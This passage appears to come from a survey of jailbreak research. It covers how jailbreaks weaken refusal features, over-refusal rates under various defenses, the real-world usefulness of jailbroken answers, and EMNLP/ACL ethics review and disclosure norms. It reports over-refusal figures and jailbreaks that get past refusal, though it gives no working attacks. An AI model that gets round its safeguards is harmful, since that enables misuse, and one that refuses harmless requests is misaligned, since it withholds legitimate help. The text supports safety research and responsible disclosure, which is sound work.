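The researchers repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers took these to be the refusal features and treated those specific to some categories as harm features. Turning down the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for randomly chosen features. This is decent evidence that the harm features activate first and then trigger refusal, though the random result for Llama suggests that some of the effect is general disruption.

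Jailbreaks seem to act mainly on the refusal features. Yeo and colleagues compared plainly worded harmful requests with versions of them reworded to look innocent. The features were weaker in the reworded versions, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Model | Attack | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| | Failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 | Succeeded | 40% | 10% |
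| | Failed | 10% | 5% |

Llama apparently still detected most of the harm in the requests it answered. However, the comparison covers only requests whose plain version the model refused, and the models refused only about 40% of the plain versions.

The paper also presents the features as useful for classification, but its results show that they are better than ordinary activations for predicting whether the model will refuse, not for catching attacks. The researchers trained simple classifiers on plain harmful and harmless requests and tested them on disguised requests that had fooled the model. They scored a classifier as correct when it called these requests harmless, because they wanted to know whether it tracked the model's refusal. On Llama, the classifier using refusal features scored 66%, and the one using ordinary activations scored 3%. The second classifier therefore called 97% of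 the successful attacks harmful, as a safety filter should.

Two choices limit the findings. The autoencoders came from pretrained models without safety training, although the team checked that they worked reasonably well on the safety-trained versions. The search also started from the refusal direction, so it could not find a refusal mechanism unrelated to it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction doesn't fully explain refusal, and uses sparse autoencoders to separate features shared by different kinds of refusal from those specific to one kind. This matters for DeepRefusal, which trains against a single direction, but Xie and colleagues tried three other ways of constructing the direction on their defended Llama 3, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

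### Refusing more or judging better

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a defense's effect comes from refusing more requests of every kind. They evaluated 28 defenses and combinations of defenses on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images and text. They read the model's answers, and also asked it whether it would comply with each request and recorded the probability it assigned to refusing.

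Long and colleagues measure two effects that a defense can have on refusal. The "safety shift" is the change in the average probability of refusal, measured separately for harmful and harmless requests. They measure improvement in "harmfulness discrimination" as the change in the distance between the two distributions of probabilities. Suppose the averages start at 0.4 for harmful requests and 0.2 for harmless ones. A defense that raises them to 0.7 and 0.5 produces a safety shift, making the model more cautious but no better at telling the requests apart. A defense that moves them to 0.7 and 0.1 improves harmfulness discrimination.

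Safety reminders in the prompt and safety fine-tuning mostly produced a shift. Reworking the request, such as by having the model first analyze the user's intention, mostly improved discrimination. Adding random noise to the input had little effect. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model's actual answers on two test sets. MOSSBench contains harmless requests that look harmful, so it is the harder test of over-refusal.

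| Defense | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Reminder to be responsible | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Intention analysis | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Reminder and intention analysis | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |
| Example refusals and fine-tuning | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |

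On MM-SafetyBench, the reminder alone added 6 points and intention analysis alone added 1, but together they added 30, with almost no loss of harmless answers. Even with both, the model answered nearly two-thirds of the harmful requests. The gain is still a good argument for combining defenses of different kinds, which the paper confusingly calls "intra-mechanism" combinations. It uses "inter-mechanism" for combinations of the same kind.

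Long and colleagues rank defenses by the average of two rates, how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. This score is forgiving, because a model that refuses everything gets 50%, and so does one that answers everything. No single defense in their main comparison scored above 58% for the smaller model on MM-SafetyBench. After fine-tuning on a dataset that emphasizes refusal, the model refused every harmful request but answered only 9% of harmless ones, and it still scored 55%, slightly above the undefended model's 52%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the training data raised the share of harmless requests it answered to 43% and barely affected safety.

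The distinction between the two mechanisms is useful, but it doesn't always hold for the model's answers as it does for its stated preferences. Adding a caption to the image counts as a discrimination defense, yet on MOSSBench it made the 13-billion-parameter model slightly worse at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. DeepRefusal would be a good candidate for the same analysis. Its over-refusal rises steadily with p, so at least some of its protection at high values of p probably comes from a safety shift.

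### Would the answers help a wrongdoer?

An attack success rate normally counts a harmful answer as a success whether or not it is accurate. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what models know about drug production, weapons and financial fraud. They questioned GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5 directly instead of grading jailbroken answers, and based the questions on technical manuals and material from underground forums.

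The models' knowledge was patchy. Their open-ended answers contained only 17% to 28% of the expected key terms, and they judged 62% to 67% of true-or-false statements correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question three times with the options reordered. The models were right all three times on 41% to 62% of the questions. They were right at least once on 82% to 84%, which Yan and colleagues interpret as considerable latent knowledge. But random guessing among four options would be right at least once in three tries 58% of the time.

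To test planning, the team wrote 150 harmless tasks with the same structure as harmful ones, and another model rated the resulting plans at 0.84 to 0.86 out of 1 for completeness. The models could organize a complicated task but often lacked the facts that a criminal version would need. A wrongdoer who already had those facts might still find the models useful.

The researchers also tested the judges used to calculate many attack success rates. They started with 50 harmful questions and accurate answers, then replaced the facts with false ones while keeping the malicious tone. Of 20 combinations of judging method and model, 13 still flagged at least 80% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. One method flagged 98% to 100% with every model, while another flagged between 0% and 60%, depending on the model.

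Whether these are mistakes depends on what the judge is meant to measure. A wrong answer is still a failure to refuse, but it isn't evidence of practical danger, so jailbreak papers from this period probably overstated the danger. That may soon change as newer models give more accurate answers. In a wider comparison of models on the same kind of multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66.5% to 70% of questions correctly all three times, depending on the subject, compared with 39% to 50% for the older GPT-4o mini.

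### How many papers, and where?

The cleanest comparison of conferences would apply one rule, such as "jailbreak" in the title, to each year's volumes of EMNLP, ACL, NAACL (ACL's North American conference), the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and a security conference. No such count seems to have been published, even for EMNLP alone, but two broader surveys and the size of the volumes allow a rough comparison. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of false references, provides the EMNLP figures for 2024 and 2025, and Yong and colleagues provide the safety counts.

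| Year | EMNLP main | EMNLP Findings | Total | Safety papers, all ACL venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,047 | 1,060 | 2,107 | 34 |
| 2024 | 1,268 | 1,003 | 2,271 | 153 |
| 2025 | 1,809 | 1,405 | 3,214 | not covered |

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers at ACL venues grew 4.5-fold while EMNLP grew by 8%. Safety's share of the program almost certainly rose, although from a very low level. The 153 safety papers in 2024 were about 2% of the roughly 7,200 papers from ACL, NAACL, EMNLP and their workshops. The change in 2025 is harder to judge because EMNLP itself grew by 42%, so the number of jailbreak papers had to grow by more than that for their share to rise. EMNLP 2025 was also slightly larger than ACL 2025 (3,086 papers) and far larger than NAACL 2025 (1,192), so a simple count of titles would favor EMNLP.

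In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) give the only estimate here that covers venues beyond ACL. They collected 223,078 works that cite at least one of 11 well-known language-processing papers, then kept those with "secur", "attack" or "defen" in the title or abstract. This left 2,782 publications from 2020 to 2024, of which about 200 (7%) appeared at ACL venues.

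The 2,782 papers include preprints that no conference had accepted, so ACL's share of the peer-reviewed work must be higher than 7%. The search terms cover much more than jailbreaks and would also catch papers that use language models to detect other kinds of attack. Lent and colleagues had separately gathered 80 security papers from ACL's archive, and only 70 of them were among the 200 that the search found. If the search missed the same proportion overall, the true number at ACL venues would be nearer 230. The estimate also combines EMNLP's main conference with Findings. ACL venues still appear to have published only a small part of the field, and EMNLP is only one of those venues.

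The most influential work mostly appeared at other venues. Of the 41 distinct works cited in Xie and colleagues' paper, 18 appeared at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML (not counting workshops and short-paper tracks), five at ACL or NAACL, and two at EMNLP. Only one of the two EMNLP papers is about jailbreaks; the other describes a dataset of ordinary conversations. Other reference lists might look different, since a paper on refusal directions is likely to draw on machine-learning conferences. But all four of the 2025 Findings papers cite the 2023 preprint by Zou and colleagues, and none cites HackAPrompt, EMNLP's own prize-winning paper.

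## How reviewers and ethics committees handled the papers

A paper about a new jailbreak can help developers protect a model, but it can also help other people misuse one, a risk known as dual use. EMNLP puts such papers through the same ethics review as any other submission.

### From flag to decision

The ethics review process begins when a reviewer, or the action editor in charge of the reviews, flags a paper and explains why. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, report that a "huge majority" of flags gave no reason, or gave one such as "None". Many others said only that the paper had no ethics section, which is optional. Alikhani and Prabhakaran advise against flagging a dataset just because someone could misuse it. A reviewer should have a more specific concern, such as harm to a marginalized community or to annotators who read disturbing material.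 By that standard, a collection of jailbreak prompts would not automatically need a full ethics review.

Ethics chairs then decide which flagged papers need an ethics review. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, written for the ACL 2025 conference, sets a 48-hour target for this decision and calls for two ethics reviewers per paper where possible. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* require only one, and estimate that about 4% of past submissions received a full review.

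Ethics reviewers look for a "substantial ethical issue", which ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define as an "increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. They should relate each issue to ACL's code of ethics, not to any one country's laws, and suggest how the authors could address it. Because this definition depends on the field's current norms, ordinary jailbreak papers probably became less likely to raise a substantial issue as they became common, even if their risk stayed the same.

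Ethics reviewers make recommendations, but the program chairs make the final decision and can reject a paper or accept it on the condition that the authors resolve the stated concerns. Ordinary reviewers and area chairs can also reject a paper on ethical grounds. An area chair did so at ACL-IJCNLP 2021, and the ethics chairs let the decision stand, but the conference's official count of ethical rejections is zero. The counts for other years may also leave out similar cases.

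### Does possible misuse count?

Under ARR's guidelines, misuse is a matter for ethics review. Their list of possible issues includes failing to consider how applications of the research could harm people and failing to discuss ways to reduce that harm.

The ACL Ethics Committee advises conference organizers to have ethics chairs consider only how the authors carried out the research, not future uses "beyond what authors discuss". Taken literally, this would stop the chairs from objecting that a jailbreak paper ignores misuse, because the authors hadn't discussed it. Authors who wrote openly about the risks would face more scrutiny than those who didn't mention them. In the same advice, the committee asks organizers to require disclosure of dual-use risks, which makes the literal reading hard to accept.

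A sensible compromise would let ethics reviewers ask for a discussion of misuse but not reject a paper over uses they had only imagined. The guidance doesn't say this explicitly. The committee's recommendations for reviewers contain both the restriction and ARR's list of dual-use issues, probably because volunteers assembled them from several older documents.

Neither ARR's guidelines nor the committee's have a rule specifically about jailbreak papers. The closest thing is a recommendation from the ethics chairs of ACL 2024. In their report, ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), they name attacks on language models as one of three prominent themes in the papers they reviewed. They advise researchers to follow the norms of computer security by seeking legal guidance before starting, protecting any data, and telling the affected company about a weakness before publishing it, so that the company has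 a chance to fix it. They add that publication can proceed "even if the vulnerabilities are remediated", but presumably meant "even if they are not".

ACL doesn't seem to have made this advice a requirement. The Ethics Committee's report, ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026), describes teaching materials, a reading list and work on an award, but no new rule on attacks. ACL has a separate policy on publication ethics, which covers topics such as plagiarism and what content is suitable for papers. In *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka present it as a statement of existing practice, so it probably didn't change much for jailbreak papers either.

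### The ethics chairs' figures

The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* collects figures from each conference's ethics chairs, partly to help future chairs estimate the workload. It has no entry for EMNLP 2025, so the table below includes ACL 2025 for comparison.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional acceptances | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
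| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | not given |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |

The two rejections at EMNLP 2023 conflict with the chairs' remark that no paper was ultimately rejected for ethical reasons. The chairs also mention 13 papers without ethical issues and 13 that the authors withdrew or the conference rejected without full review. These, the 55 conditional acceptances and the two rejections add up to exactly 83. The two rejections were therefore probably either recommendations that the program chairs did not follow or rejections on other grounds.

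Ethics flags rose from 83 in 2023 to 369 in 2024, while the number of papers that received an ethics review fell from 83 to 73. EMNLP moved to ARR between the two years, and many of the flags there had no reason attached, so the rise doesn't mean that research became correspondingly more dangerous.

A conditional acceptance also didn't always mean that a paper appeared at the conference. For ACL 2024, the 51 papers in that column are those in which ethics reviewers found minor issues (24) or major ones (27). According to the chairs' report, authors committed only 26 of them to the conference, 19 with minor issues and seven with major ones. ACL accepted 12 of the 19. It accepted three of the seven, after the authors had responded and senior area chairs had recommended acceptance. So only 15 of the 51 papers appeared at ACL 2024. If EMNLP's chairs counted the same way that year, many of their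 47 papers may never have appeared at EMNLP.

The report also shows that a recommendation to reject may have little effect. ACL's ethics reviewers recommended rejecting four papers, but authors committed only one to the conference, which rejected it. The other three may have appeared elsewhere, since ARR lets authors revise and resubmit papers.

The figures aren't broken down by topic and don't identify individual papers, so they don't show how many jailbreak papers reviewers flagged or whether ethics reviewers treated attacks more strictly than other work. The 2023 chairs mention that the papers they handled themselves typically raised questions about approval for research on human subjects, a separate issue from jailbreaking.

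The clearest case is HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking contest that won an award at EMNLP 2023. Its organizers, Learn Prompting (2023), released an anonymized dataset of the contestants' prompts and recommended it to anyone studying AI behavior or building defenses. Attackers could read it too, although the contest's target phrase was harmless. The award suggests that publishing attack data openly did not prevent a paper from being recognized at EMNLP.

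### What researchers think and what they write down

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), published in the Findings of EMNLP, is one of the main studies of dual use in language research. It reports an anonymous online survey of researchers and practitioners about the misuse of their work. The survey had 23 questions and ran from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support from their institutions.

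These percentages come from 48 people who chose to answer a survey on this subject and so were probably more concerned about it than most. Only three worked in Asia and one in Africa.

*Thorny Roses* also proposes a dual-use checklist of eight questions. It suggests adding them to the Responsible NLP Checklist, the form that authors complete for ARR. The first five questions cover the intended use of what the researchers produce and whether others could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The other three ask whether the authors sought help in limiting misuse, had relevant ethics training, and had an ethics board review the work for dual use. Two years later, the Responsible NLP Checklist still had only one general question about risks.

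Lent and colleagues reply that the checklist doesn't help much with security research, because the answer to most questions about possible harmful uses will be "yes". This is a good objection to those questions, since a reviewer can't use them to tell careful papers from careless ones if every jailbreak paper gets the same answers. The questions on prevention would be more useful, because only some authors take precautions.

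Lent and colleagues also read the 80 security papers they had collected from ACL's archive to see whether each discussed ethics, misuse or coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a system about a weakness before making it public. They had found the papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024, by searching for "security" combined with terms for particular kinds of attack, such as "adversarial" and "backdoor".

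Of the 80 papers, 41 had no discussion of ethics. The number without a substantive discussion is probably higher, because any paper with a dedicated ethics section was counted as discussing ethics, however little the section contained. About 37% of the papers mentioned misuse. Some teams that proposed defenses considered their work impossible to misuse, while another warned that attackers could study its defense to get around it. None of the 80 papers reported any coordinated disclosure.

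That last result is weaker evidence about jailbreak papers than it seems. The search terms didn't include "jailbreak", and many of the papers attacked older models such as BERT, or small models that the researchers had trained themselves. For the models they had trained themselves, there was no company to warn. Some authors may also have warned a company without mentioning it in the paper. However, the papers that tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't report any disclosure either, though it would have been fairly easy.

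English appeared in 97% of the multilingual safety papers, and only one paper, on Tibetan, dealt with what Lent and colleagues consider a truly low-resource language. They point out that a weakness in such a language endangers everyone, since an attacker can use it without belonging to the community that speaks the language. But they also warn against using a language merely for security tests without consulting its speakers. A drawback of waiting for consent is that the weakness remains open in the meantime.

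### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

Until 2025, readers usually couldn't see what authors had told reviewers about risk. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, partly in the hope that publishing them would make authors think harder about their answers.

For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected all 3,214 checklists from the main conference and Findings, which contained 73,922 answers. They extracted the answers with a language model, and a manual check of 2,911 items found three errors. Their best-known result, that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, comes from the 1,809 main-conference papers, though Findings showed a similar pattern.

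The form asks whether the authors discussed any potential risks, so a "no" means only that the paper doesn't discuss them, and "dismissed" is too strong a word. Most of the 53% may not have answered "no" at all. That share would be about 960 papers, but the analysis of "no" answers covers only 223 for this question, or 12% of the main-conference papers. The rest presumably chose "not applicable", which is reasonable for some papers on grammar or translation but a poor answer for a paper on jailbreaks. Jinnath and Zhao don't separate the results by subject, so jailbreak authors may have discussed risks much more often than average.

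The evidence of carelessness is stronger. Among the 223 papers that answered "no" on risks, 17.1% left the explanation blank. Across all questions, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or no longer than ten words, although a short explanation can be perfectly adequate. In 15.5% of main-conference checklists, authors contradicted themselves, for example by answering "no" when asked whether they had used or created any data, code or models, and then "yes" when asked whether they had documented them. (The abstract gives 6%.)

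"Yes" answers aren't always reliable either. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who claimed to discuss risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. They recommend that reviewers look more closely at papers that don't discuss risks, and that the form require an explanation. Requiring an explanation would be easy, but it could just lead authors to write more stock phrases.

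### Publish or hold back?

Most of the arguments for publishing jailbreak research come from computer security. Lent and colleagues point out that security researchers have largely rejected secrecy as a defense, because it is hard to maintain and makes people feel safer than they are. They also want more authors to release their code, since 36% of the papers they sampled had no working public code. They argue that criminals will find the time to rebuild an attack from its description, but defenders are busy and benefit more from ready-made code.

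This is plausible for companies with a security team, but the evidence supports both sides. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited weaknesses within a day of disclosure. This suggests that defenders need information quickly, but also that they would be better off getting it before attackers do.

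*Thorny Roses* summarizes earlier arguments against outright bans on research: countries rarely agree on what to forbid, nobody can reliably predict which results will prove harmful, and laws soon fall behind the science. Limiting access to data and code is less drastic but also shuts out people with legitimate uses for them.

The best argument for restraint in publishing is that a language model is harder to repair than ordinary software. A small patch can often fix a software bug, but fixing a model may require expensive retraining, and some weaknesses may be inherent in how developers train models, as Wei and colleagues argued about competing objectives. Publishing an attack could therefore leave users exposed for a long time. Developers of openly released models also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a fix protects only those who install it.

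A warning is useful even when a full repair isn't possible, because the company can train against the particular attack or add a filter, and its customers can decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the company 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For open models, they suggest trying to alert the developer or the hosting site. Disclosure gets harder when a study covers dozens of models, because each notice takes personal correspondence, but conferences tend to reward large experiments.

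If authors told the affected company about a flaw early, they would also largely spare reviewers an awkward choice. Lent and colleagues describe a hypothetical reviewer who works for a company and receives an anonymous paper revealing a serious flaw in one of its products. The reviewer can warn the company and break peer-review confidentiality, or say nothing and leave users at risk.

On balance, publishing findings and defenses seems better than keeping them secret, especially when the attack is already circulating online. Releasing code or prompts that work immediately against a current model is a separate decision, which requires weighing the benefit to defenders against the help to people who couldn't have built the attack themselves. Warning the company first has a much smaller downside. For EMNLP 2023, 105 days passed between the direct-submission deadline and the decisions, so authors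 who warned the company the day they submitted could have given 90 days' notice without delaying publication.
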